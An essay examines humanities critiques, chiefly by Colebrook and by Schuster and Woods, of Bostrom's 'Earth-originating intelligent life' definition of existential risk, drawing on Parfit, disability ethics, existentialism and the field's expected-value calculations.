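# The Criticism That Existential-Risk Thinking Treats Intelligence as the Value to Be Preserved

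## What existential risk means and why extinction is ranked worst

An existential risk is a danger that could destroy humanity's entire future, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors unable to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, from 2002, names "Earth-originating intelligent life" as the thing at stake. Critics, most of them in the humanities, object to the word "intelligent". Colebrook (2018), in *Lives worth living*, argues that Bostrom wants to preserve an ability, and that in his scheme only the loss of that ability counts as extinction, while the destruction of a people is "merely" genocide. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, repeat her criticism and add that Bostrom would trade the fragile, mortal condition of human beings for something more calculated and secure. Defenders, chiefly existential-risk researchers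 and sympathetic philosophers, answer that they value lives that go well, and that intelligence is at most a condition for such lives. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes the underlying wish as a desire for large numbers of beings with high welfare throughout the long future.

The disagreement is about what kind of value intelligence has. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. Money has instrumental value. Biodiversity is a harder case, because people who agree that it is useful may still be unsure whether its loss would be bad if it harmed nobody. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. A painting has no moral status, however precious it is, since a vandal who slashes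 it wrongs the owner or the public and not the canvas. A being could have sentience without intelligence, or the reverse, at least in principle. A mouse feels pain but cannot do algebra, and a machine might do algebra and feel nothing. If final value lies in how sentient lives go, intelligence matters for what it does for those lives. The critics suspect that existential-risk thinking implicitly treats intelligence as having final value.

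### The definitions of 2002 and 2013

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the definition to a risk that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a lasting and severe loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The second wording is still in use, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, repeats it almost word for word.

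Besides extinction, both versions cover permanent tyranny and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The new word "premature" allows for the fact that everything dies eventually, if only when the universe runs down. Bostrom counts an extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, his term for having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible.

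The larger change is that "potential" became "potential for desirable future development". The 2002 definition didn't say what the potential was for, but the list of disasters that followed implied that it was for "posthumanity". One class of disaster, the "crunch", was a future in which human life continues but can never develop into something posthuman. Working from the 2002 wording, Torres (2015) objected in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that no fact could settle what "potential" means. An anarcho-primitivist, for example, might think that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Adding "desirable" makes this disagreement explicit but does not end it. Bostrom says outright that the concept is partly evaluative, so nobody can apply all of it without first judging which futures are good. This helps the defenders somewhat, because a highly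 intelligent but miserable civilisation could now count as a catastrophe. But the definition still describes the life whose future is at stake as "intelligent".

### "Humanity" as a wider group than *Homo sapiens*

The 2013 paper also uses "humanity" in an unusual sense, to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Bostrom says explicitly that he does not mean the biological species. He sees no reason to think that the "biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". Biologists define a species partly by which animals can interbreed. If people evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer have children with anyone alive today, they would have left *Homo sapiens*, but that need not be terrible. Bostrom thinks the change might be very desirable, depending on what they had become. He adds that permanently preventing every such transformation might itself be an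 existential catastrophe. This is a much stronger claim, and a person could reject it while accepting the rest.

Greaves reaches a similar conclusion by slightly different reasoning. She asks what makes the loss of humans worse than the loss of another species, and answers that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to have increased their own population and living standards. Any successor with both properties could replace humans without catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view. Her best definition of extinction in the relevant sense is therefore the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's formula does not include the word "sentient", so someone who read only his formula could reasonably wonder whether the capacity to feel mattered at all.

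Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "intelligent" in a footnote as "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture", although Schuster and Woods complain that he never really defines the term. This definition sets a threshold but doesn't rank those who meet it. It also resolves a puzzle Torres raised about whether a volcanic winter that killed every human but spared the chimpanzees would count as an extinction. It would, because chimpanzees, though clever, have no science. But Bostrom gives no argument in the footnote for drawing the line at those four achievements, and a critic may still ask why they should determine whose disappearance is an extinction.

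Torres uses two stories to test whether existential risk should be defined by the survival of the species or of intelligence. In the first, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. Hardly anyone would mourn the loss of *Homo sapiens*, but under a definition tied to the species it would wrongly count as a catastrophe. In the second, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, become superintelligent, kill every human being and then flourish across the cosmos. Under the 2002 wording, this is not an existential disaster, because intelligent life from Earth has survived with its potential intact. A defender could use the later wording to reply that a future founded on that slaughter is not desirable. That reply works only for someone who thinks a future's desirability depends partly on how it came about,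 and the definition leaves that open.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for setting extinction apart from every other disaster comes from a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is about 7.9 billion deaths and the second is about 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, though he expected most people to choose the first.

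Parfit's reason is how much of the future would be lost if the last 1% also died. Survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if its whole possible history were a single day, Parfit says, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

What extinction would destroy depends on one's view of value. A utilitarian counts the happiness of everyone who would have lived. Parfit also considered a view on which the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community matter most, and on which their highest achievements lie in centuries to come. Intelligence is tied much more closely to what is valuable on this second view, because these achievements require beings who can do physics and write symphonies, while the utilitarian's future requires beings who can be happy.

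To get from Parfit's comparison to a ranking of risks, Bostrom adopts what he presents as a simplified version of one class of moral theories. It assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, whether or not the person exists yet. On these assumptions, the total value of possible future lives is far greater than the loss from any disaster that leaves those lives possible. The conclusion depends most on the last assumption. Someone who thinks that a person who never comes to exist has lost nothing would not count possible future lives in the total. Bostrom points out that one can also reach his conclusion without adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and extinction would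 end that project.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about majority opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, putting questions like his to 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction should be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. Parfit's guess was therefore right, and he knew he was disagreeing with most people.

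### Three families of views on extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has worked in the field and become one of its prominent critics, sorts the possible positions by distinguishing between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the process, including any dying and suffering it involves, and being extinct is the state afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but the three families of views disagree about the state that follows. A peaceful example shows how they differ. Suppose that everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last human dies of old age.

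If everyone chose not to have children and humanity died out without anyone suffering, an equivalence view would hold that nothing bad had happened, because extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. The utilitarian Jan Narveson concluded on such grounds that humanity has no duty to perpetuate itself, and Torres also holds an equivalence view. On a further-loss view, the same outcome is a calamity because of everything that will never exist. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children the greatest crime conceivable, and Parfit and Bostrom also hold further-loss views. Pro-extinctionists think the empty world is an improvement. The usual example is David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but accepts extinction only if it comes about peacefully, through people not having children.

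The same division shows up in Parfit's wars. Nearly everyone thinks a catastrophe gets worse with each death, but they disagree about what extinction adds when the last person dies. The equivalence theorist thinks it adds nothing further, the further-loss theorist thinks it makes the catastrophe much worse, and the pro-extinctionist thinks it makes the catastrophe less bad.

Ranking extinction worst by a wide margin is therefore a position in moral philosophy, and the people who hold it generally know this. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that his category of sudden extinctions rests on an implicit assumption that it is not worse to be alive. His 2013 paper denies that existential catastrophe is bad by definition. Greaves lists grounds on which a reasonable person might disagree: a theory of population ethics that gives no weight to merely possible people, a very strong priority for relieving suffering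 over adding happiness, or the harm humans do to other animals.

Public opinion does not settle the matter either. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports surveys in which 66% to 70% of American and Chinese respondents said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 6% to 9% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither. Those who answered "bad" may have been thinking of the deaths, the lost future, or both, so many of them could hold equivalence views.

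### The field since 2002

Existential-risk researchers do not all share Bostrom's starting point. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field to his 2002 paper and describe three overlapping waves of work, none of which has replaced another. The first combined total utilitarianism, the view that more well-being is always better, even when it comes from adding happy people, with transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. The second grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. It brought in money, new research centres and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2015 two of its members, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, proposed defining an existential risk, without reference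 to intelligence, by the loss of "a large fraction of expected value".

The third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its members look less at single causes, such as an asteroid or a virus, and more at how food, energy and political systems fail together. They do not share one ethical view. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, holds that a catastrophe is bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings", which is an equivalence view held within the field itself. Many others simply speak of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

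Beard and Torres judge longtermism and the systems approach to be the two dominant schools today, and "in many ways incompatible". They place themselves in the third wave, so they describe the first two partly as rivals, and their history ends in 2020. If their account is roughly right, though, criticism of the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" applies directly to the first wave and hardly at all to the third. How far it applies to longtermists depends on what they include in "value".

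The institutions have changed as well. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). In its farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, the institute observed that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and university centres now pursue topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) describes centres at Cambridge and Chicago where epidemiologists, economists and physicists, among others, study several such risks together, though most centres keep to one, such as nuclear war or climate change. Cambridge's first master's class in global risk, about 30 students from 14 countries, was due to graduate in July 2026. Some of the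 pressure for change comes from within the field. *Democratising Risk*, a critique by scholars of existential risk, calls on the field to state its moral assumptions openly and let more people share in its judgements.

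## Colebrook: extinction as the loss of an ability

Claire Colebrook is a professor of English at Penn State University whose work draws heavily on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Her chapter "Lives Worth Living" came out in 2018 in *After Extinction*, a collection of essays from a conference on what follows an extinction. As Pleniceanu explains in *Book Review*, Colebrook thinks that anyone who talks about extinction is also asking which lives are worth living and what is worth saving, and that people ask the same things about disabled lives. She calls the question of whether a life is worth living "offensive" in the military sense, because it works as an attack on people who do not fit a narrow idea of the normal.

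Her case against Bostrom has five steps:

1. People who write about catastrophic risk define humanity by a concept of personhood, which does not coincide with the human species.
2. To be a person in this sense is to have a certain ability. For Bostrom, that ability is intelligence.
3. A catastrophe therefore counts as extinction only if it ends intelligence. The destruction of a people leaves intelligence in the world, so it counts "merely" as genocide.
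4. Anyone who makes an ability the test of what must survive is separating good lives from lives that are less worth saving.
5. People already do this when they judge that a disabled life is not worth living. Those who set out to save humanity on these terms extend the judgement to the whole future.

Colebrook makes the points about personhood, intelligence and genocide in a few dense lines, which Schuster and Woods quote in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. The word "merely" is hers, not Bostrom's. She also writes of a "logic of extinction" in his framework, which Schuster and Woods explain as permission to rank human lives by intelligence. This accusation is much more serious than the claim about definitions and needs separate support.

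Bostrom would accept the claim about definitions, since he says that by "humanity" he does not mean the species. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what extinction would destroy, gives two examples of other writers who separate the two. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a future in which the human species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" is lost, probably including people's knowledge of those who came before them and their connection to those who will come after. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, writes that humanity, not the individual human, is remarkable in ecological terms, and points to people's ability to cooperate. Neither gives intelligence the role it has in Bostrom's definition. What is lost in Frick's example is at least partly a relationship between generations, so a writer can distinguish humanity from the species without defining humanity by a mental ability.

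### Personhood and cognitive disability

In ordinary speech a person is a human being, but many philosophers since John Locke, in the seventeenth century, have used the word to mean a being that can reason and is aware of itself as the same being at different times. By this definition a newborn baby is not yet a person, but an alien with these abilities would be. According to Pleniceanu, Colebrook traces this ideal of a person further back, to the Greek idea of a rational and capable subject. She contrasts it with the fact that human beings are by nature dependent.

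The narrow sense of "person" has its most disturbing consequences for people with severe cognitive disabilities. The contemporary moral philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan hold that a being's moral status depends on its own characteristics, above all its psychological capacities, and that its species does not matter in itself. If capacities settle moral status, human beings whose capacities are no greater than a chimpanzee's should have a status similar to the chimpanzee's. But researchers have done painful experiments on chimpanzees that hardly anyone would allow on a human being. To be consistent, people must either treat chimpanzees far better or give up the belief that every human being has a higher status. Singer has used the argument mainly to raise the standing of animals.

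The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the implication for disabled people as "philosophical blowback" from the debates on animal rights and abortion. Some critics, including the philosophers Licia Carlson and Eva Feder Kittay, find the comparison with animals itself unnecessary and offensive.

Kittay, whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, also attacks the argument's main premise. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood*, Kittay (2005) replies to McMahan that an account of moral personhood must include a being's relationships as well as its intrinsic psychological capacities. A list of capacities leaves out the fact that a woman who will never speak is still somebody's daughter and lives among people who care for her and to whom she responds. But relationships usually create obligations only for the people in them. McMahan could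 grant that parents owe their own child special care and still ask why a stranger owes that child more than he owes a chimpanzee. Kittay therefore needs a relationship that everyone has and that binds everyone, such as being some mother's child. Chimpanzees have mothers too, so she must explain why having a human mother is different, and her opponents will suspect that her explanation relies on species membership after all.

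The two sides also disagree about whether an argument can overturn a firm moral conviction. Kittay holds that no argument should make us give up the conviction that it would be terribly wrong to perform a dangerous and useless experiment on someone who cannot consent. McMahan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that even convictions this firm must face scrutiny, especially when they conflict with other deeply held convictions. Singer gives them no presumptive authority. So when an argument leads to the conclusion that some disabled people count for less, Kittay infers that one of the premises is false, while Singer is prepared to accept the conclusion if he can find no fault in the premises.

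Colebrook and Kittay raise similar objections to measuring a life by ability, but Kittay wants to secure full moral standing for every human being. Colebrook has defended the idea that the human species has no intrinsic value, and she distrusts appeals to one great human family. She is closer to Singer, McMahan and Bostrom than to Kittay on whether the species itself is what matters, but she objects to what Bostrom values instead.

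Colebrook's argument also depends on connecting the debate about moral status to the debate about existential risk, but the two address different questions. Singer and McMahan ask how much an individual counts. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is about what would have to disappear for a catastrophe to be of the worst kind, and it contains no theory of an individual's moral status.

### Threshold and scale

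The argument is missing a distinction between a threshold and a scale. A threshold means that there can be no value, or much less of it, without some minds of a certain kind, while a scale means that more intelligence brings more worth. Suppose that a desert town can exist only while somebody there knows how to run the pumps. The town would end if the last engineer died without teaching anyone, but it doesn't follow that the engineer's life is worth more than a baby's, or that a brilliant engineer is worth more than a competent one. Someone can likewise believe that a future worth having must contain beings who can reason, and that everyone in it counts equally.

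In her own words about Bostrom, Colebrook describes a threshold. She says that in his scenarios an ability "needs to be preserved", which can be done without ranking the people who have it. The phrase "hierarchies of intelligence" appears in Schuster and Woods's account of her argument. They may well be right about what she meant, but Bostrom's definitions contain no such hierarchy. Bostrom (2009) repeated his 2002 formula without adding degrees of intelligence. The four achievements in his 2013 footnote, which include science, set a minimum that a form of life either meets or doesn't. When he adds up the value of future lives, he gives no extra weight to more intelligent people.

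In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, and separately consider whether, and in what circumstances, an AI has moral status. If they thought intelligence alone gave a being moral status, they would have had little reason to treat this as a separate question.

Schuster and Woods add that Bostrom places some trust in IQ tests. But an IQ score measures intelligence, and treating it as a measure of worth takes a further step, just as it would to treat patients' lung capacity as a measure of how much they matter.

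All this tells against the accusation that Bostrom's definition ranks living people by intelligence. Two other parts of Colebrook's case survive it.

First, even a threshold leaves some people out. Imagine an infection that killed nobody but left every human being, and every child born afterwards, with a severe cognitive disability, while simple automatic machinery kept everyone fed, safe and content. Nobody could develop science any more. Read literally, Bostrom's footnote would then imply that intelligent life from Earth had gone extinct, although eight billion people were alive and many of them were enjoying life. This is what Colebrook describes, because the definition treats the end of an ability as the end of humanity. Most people would probably call the infection a catastrophe, but many would hesitate to call it an extinction. A defender can answer that the label matters little, since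 the infection would still have destroyed humanity's potential, and that nothing in the definition makes the survivors' happiness worth less than anyone else's. That is a fair answer to the charge of ranking, but it doesn't explain why people who are still alive should fall outside "humanity".

The second is that Bostrom does seem to use a scale when he compares whole futures. In his "crunch", the future in which humanity never becomes posthuman, people could be as intelligent as anyone alive today, well above any plausible threshold, and Bostrom would still think that something of enormous value had been lost. Greater intelligence is presumably not the only thing missing, since he also hopes for longer, happier and far more numerous lives, but it is part of what he hopes for.

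Whether this amounts to ranking lives depends on another distinction, between how well a life goes for the person living it and how much that person counts. A parent can hope that a deaf child will one day hear without thinking that deaf children matter less. Bostrom can likewise say that posthumans' lives might go better than ours but that our interests would still count as much as theirs. Defenders argue similarly when they say that intelligence matters as a condition of good lives.

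Many Deaf people would dispute the parent's assumption that hearing would make the child's life better, and scholars of disability have raised the same objection to enhancement in general. The philosopher Melinda Hall argues in *The Bioethics of Enhancement* that debates about improving human beings rest on assumptions about which lives are worth living, and that these assumptions are fundamentally about disability. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Commemorating Foucault I* (2019) endorses her argument and calls disability the impetus for research on enhancement. If Hall is right, the judgement that greater ability makes a life better may contain a prejudice about people with less ability, even when the person making it sincerely believes that everyone counts equally. This seems to be the most promising way to defend Colebrook's claim about ranked lives. But it turns her claim into one about where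 Bostrom's ideals come from, which needs evidence of how people formed and applied those ideals, and the wording of a definition can't provide that evidence.

Existential-risk researchers need not share the prejudice. Some of them argue that disabled people have much to contribute to managing risks, including global ones.

### "Humanity" as one form of life

In her later books and interviews, Colebrook puts less weight on intelligence and more on the word "humanity". Interviewed by Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues for *Extinction and the Anthropocene* (2022), she asked them to picture two circles. One contains every human being who has ever lived. The other contains everyone who has thought of themselves as a subject with human rights, tied to all other humans who have such rights. The circles overlap, but the second is much more recent. Colebrook thinks that when people dread the end of humanity,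 they are dreading the loss of this second group, the species "in a self-recognising form".

Colebrook describes that form as the life of private individuals in modern states, who own property, manage their own funds and drive their own cars from their own plots of land to private offices. They imagine that everyone will eventually live this way, with a laptop and a smartphone. According to Colebrook, they have destroyed many other ways of life in the name of the human, including nomadic and stateless ones. In Australia, one of her examples, European colonists assumed that the land they were invading was untouched and brought in their own agriculture, so colonisation, as she puts it, "was climate change".

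In *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), Colebrook draws on Hollywood films to argue that the wish to save the world is a parochial attachment to one way of living in it. Afshari (2026) summarises several of her readings in a review of the book. In *Avatar*, Americans threaten the world of an alien people, the Na'vi, but America also redeems itself by discovering its better self there. In *Interstellar*, a father must choose between his family and the survival of humanity. Colebrook sees the film as justifying death and sacrifice by the need to preserve "our" life, meaning the life of a family and a species.

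On this view, the desire to survive is part of the danger. Colebrook told Bennett and colleagues that accepting "that this world will end" would be the first step to living well. People who believe their world is too important to fail will do anything to keep it going, including fighting wars and propping up markets. If they accepted that it will end, they could stop trying to save the banks and the housing market and think about how else to live. In a starker version, from an August 2020 discussion published in *A Conversation on “Ecology, Extinction, and Posthumanism” with Claire Colebrook* (Datta, 2025), only the death of the ethical and political subject can open up other ways of surviving. This is still a hope for survival of a kind, because Colebrook wants certain people to stop being what they are rather than to die.

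Colebrook's advice depends on what she means by "this world". Bennett and colleagues asked whether she was using "extinction" in two senses, for the death of the species and for the end of a way of life. She answered that she was being vague on purpose, because people already confuse the two when they talk about saving humanity. That observation is shrewd, but her vagueness makes her advice hard to assess. A person might accept the end of the private car, or even of the nation state, with some relief. A pandemic that kills everyone, including the stateless and the nomadic, would be much harder to accept. Colebrook also points out that the species is certain to die out eventually. Bostrom agrees, which is why his definition includes the word "premature". Someone can accept that humanity will end in a billion years and still work hard to prevent it from ending this century.

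Bennett and colleagues also asked why we should expect people who accept extinction to live well, when they might just as easily live more recklessly and selfishly than ever. Colebrook replied with examples of people who already refuse profit and extraction, such as community groups that are withdrawing their support from the state. These examples show that such a life is possible, but not that accepting extinction leads people to it.

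Colebrook and Bostrom also use "humanity" in somewhat different senses. Bostrom's humanity could include beings with no property, no families and no human bodies. It also fully includes stateless hunters, because every human society has had people capable of developing culture and technology. The two senses are closest when they concern the future. Colebrook complains that capitalist humanism has no tolerance for forms of life "not blessed with technological maturity", and "technological maturity" is Bostrom's own term.

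Colebrook's critics have accused her of the same parochialism she criticises in others. Afshari objects that the other worlds in the book can still seem distant and "safely other", and that readers who sympathise with them are never pushed to criticise themselves. Colebrook concedes something similar. She told Bennett and colleagues that she tends to "smuggle my own attachments into heaven", because she looks for alternatives to the present world in the French theory and Romantic literature she already loves.

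### Whether the criticism can do without calculation

Colebrook condemns Bostrom for a logic of "appropriation, extension, survival, and calculus". Schuster and Woods admire the attack, but they think her own writing does not wholly escape calculation or the wish to persist, and that she perhaps does not fully admit it. They argue that nobody's writing wholly escapes them, because all reasoning involves some weighing and comparing. One can still use technical reason to take apart the hierarchies it helped to build without giving it final authority.

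In a 2022 interview, Bennett and colleagues put to Colebrook an objection from the literary critic Timothy Clark, who saw no point in denouncing humanism without a better norm in mind. She answered that every way of living draws on its surroundings and changes the climate. Some peoples have altered their climates a little, while the global system of industries and states leaves no other life possible. She said it would be better to think of "differences of degree". This is a reasonable answer, but Colebrook then has to judge how much damage each way of life does, and to how many others, before she can say that one is worse.

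Schuster and Woods's other reason is political. They say that durable institutions for collective justice have to calculate people's rights and obligations to one another, even while they keep questioning the limits of such calculation. The point applies especially to disability, although they do not make that connection. A city that wants to support its disabled residents must work out how many hours of care each of them needs and who will pay, which it can do without measuring what anyone is worth. If officials refused on principle to measure need, the people with the greatest needs would probably suffer most.

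Schuster and Woods also disagree with Colebrook about care. They want to base an ethics on how vulnerable beings look after one another, an idea they take partly from Martin Heidegger. Colebrook is suspicious even of this, because Heidegger ranked beings by whether they have a "world" to care about: human beings have one, animals are poor in world, and stones have none. Schuster and Woods note this objection but keep care in their ethics. Kittay's defence of her daughter's standing rests on relationships of care between human beings, so if Colebrook rejected care entirely, she would lose the best-developed argument against ranking people by ability.

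Schuster and Woods also suggest recognising other kinds of intelligence, including ecological, emotional and ethical, alongside Bostrom's. This would broaden the ideal and might make a cleverer machine look less like an improvement on humanity. It would do less to help people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, because someone who scores low on one kind of intelligence may score low on all of them, and the ideal would still consist of abilities.

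## Schuster and Woods: the calculating self

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom tries to calculate what extinction would cost. He takes over Parfit's billion more habitable years, and adds that at least a billion people could live on Earth sustainably. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts about a century. Suppose that someone could lower the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

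10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. An expected gain is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. There is only one chance in a hundred million that this person's effort will make the difference, but the calculation values it as highly as certainly saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ a conservative figure, because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, he arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He allows this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and then supposes a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

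0.01 × 10⁵² lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The paper gives the answer as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰, ten billion times too small. Correcting the slip strengthens Bostrom's conclusion. The slip also suggests that people have little feeling for numbers this large, since the wrong answer looks just as impressive as the right one.

Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than certainly saving a billion lives, but his conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ lives at stake doesn't support this. On that estimate, the reduction would have to be at least 10⁻⁷ to match a billion lives, and the reduction in his first example is ten times smaller. To justify the word "tiniest", he has to count descendants spread across space, and his largest totals also depend on minds in computers. He counts a year of such a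 mind's experience as equal to a year of human life, and he also expresses the total as 10⁷¹ basic computational operations. His largest totals therefore assume that what matters about a person doesn't require a human body.

He uses these numbers to derive "maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He describes it as at best a rule of thumb, because preventing such a catastrophe is not the only moral end.

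Joshua Schuster, who teaches English at Western University in Ontario, and Derek Woods, a media scholar at McMaster University, object to the whole way of thinking behind such calculations. In *Calamity Theory* (2021), they write that "rational" here means quantification and mathematical calculation, along with the kind of probability theory insurers use. They criticise the idea of a calculating self that stands apart from the world and governs it by measuring and maximising.

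Schuster gives an example in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast. He had listened to a well-known scholar of existential risk lecture on making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster says that most of the volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he heard nothing about asking for their consent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's sum could still treat consent as a limit on what anyone may do, and maxipok allows that. But nothing in the sum would prompt the lecturer to ask the islanders, and if a minute reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives, their refusal will seem to do great harm.

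Schuster and Woods have similar worries about proposals to control people. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the book's third chapter, they report that several thinkers in the field, including Bostrom, have suggested pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government, as the most likely way to stop anyone bent on destroying the world. Schuster and Woods doubt that surveillance would stop everyone, and they expect it to create existential risks of its own. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested biologically altering people, especially men, to make them behave better. Schuster and Woods would rather change how men and women live together, by persuasion and consent.

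In the interview, Woods says that the book deals mainly with the field's early philosophical model, and that many people who now work under the same name do policy research that makes little use of it. Schuster credits Bostrom with imagination and thinks this kind of speculation about utopias and disasters is worth doing.

Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* won praise in literary studies. The publisher's description quotes the *ALH Online Review*, which called it "a slender but essential volume" and admired its grasp of statistical modelling as well as continental philosophy. Bould's (2023) review in *American Literary History*, *Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory*, opens with rising carbon dioxide, exhausted soils and military budgets that far exceed spending on the climate. Readers who start from those dangers probably need little persuading that Bostrom has his priorities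 wrong, so their praise is weak evidence that the philosophical argument works.

### The word "existential"

Schuster and Woods begin that argument by complaining that they have never seen anyone in the field, in any interview or essay, discuss what "existential" means. They find this strange because people in the field pride themselves on crossing disciplines, and existentialist philosophers have written about mortality and anxiety for well over a century.

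Schuster and Woods's complaint about the word "existential" seems mistaken. Bostrom uses it only as a label for risks to whether something goes on existing, which doesn't commit him to a view about Jean-Paul Sartre. But the rest of their argument doesn't depend on the word. It concerns what has to be true of a life for anything in it to matter, and it would be just as good or bad if Bostrom had written about "terminal risk".

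Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked at Bostrom's institute, took an informal poll of transhumanists and found many "clearly existentialist in outlook". They had turned to transhumanism in search of a meaningful life. Schuster and Woods think these people have misunderstood where meaning comes from.

### Mortality, care and other people

Existentialists start from a particular person, in a body and in the middle of a life, rather than from God, human nature or a set of axioms. A neurologist might learn everything about a widow's brain without knowing her grief as she knows it. She is also a body that the neurologist can examine, and Simone de Beauvoir called this double condition the "irreducible ambiguity" of lived experience. Schuster and Woods claim only that no outside description can replace the view from within, not that the mind is made of anything special.

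To an existentialist, mortality, or "finitude", is more than a biological fact. Because life is short and nobody has set its purpose in advance, each person has to decide what to do with it. Unlike an immortal, who could learn every instrument in any order and lose nothing, a woman who spends ten years learning the cello gives up whatever else she might have done in those years, and this is part of why the cello matters to her.

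"Care", in Heidegger's sense (which is not kindness), means that people find themselves already involved in a world where some things matter, before they have any theory about it. A carpenter reaches for a hammer because the roof leaks and his family is getting wet, without first perceiving a neutral object and then assigning it a value as a hammer. This is a difficulty for the calculating self because it can only weigh things that already matter to it, and weighing them can't explain why they matter.

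On this account, caring for oneself always involves other people. Later philosophers, including Emmanuel Levinas and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought Heidegger still said too little about them. Schuster and Woods agree, and complain that the human being in Heidegger's philosophy has no sex, race or parents, and doesn't eat. They prefer de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about living as a woman or as a Black man among people who treat you as less than a full subject. They also don't think all care is good, and quote the philosopher María Puig de la Bellacasa, who points out that care can exhaust the carer and oppress the person cared for.

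Existentialists had thought about extinction long before Bostrom. In 1873 Friedrich Nietzsche imagined clever beasts on a distant star who invented knowledge and had to die when the star cooled. He added that when the human intellect is gone, nothing will have happened. He took this as a reason to live boldly without hoping for permanence. Thirty years earlier, Søren Kierkegaard had imagined generations succeeding one another like leaves in a forest, and found the thought so bleak that only religious faith could answer it. Neither was asking how to prevent extinction, which people could not yet cause.

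### Removing what one meant to protect

Schuster and Woods accuse Bostrom of wanting to "de-existentialize the human", that is, to replace a fragile, mortal and dependent life with one made secure by a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any human's. They summarize his position as "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". If anything matters to people only because they are fragile, mortal and dependent, this change would destroy what it was supposed to save.

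They illustrate the point with chess. Part of playing a game is that neither player can foresee all the moves. They suggest that a program that always wins removes this uncertainty and in effect abolishes the game. But people have kept playing chess with one another for decades since computers became unbeatable, and they seem to enjoy it as much as ever. Such a program ends the contest between human and machine, but it would end chess only if people let it make all their moves.

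The larger argument also moves too quickly from security to invulnerability. A being who lived for ten thousand years could still fail or lose a friend. Bostrom himself writes that "we cannot completely eliminate existential risk", since a collapse of the vacuum that began a billion years ago in some remote galaxy might reach us at any moment. Schuster and Woods observe that even transhuman minds would have to reckon with the end of the universe. They also quote Levinas, who thought that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite and that the idea of such a being is self-contradictory. If he was right, no technology could produce one, and posthumans would still have anxieties.

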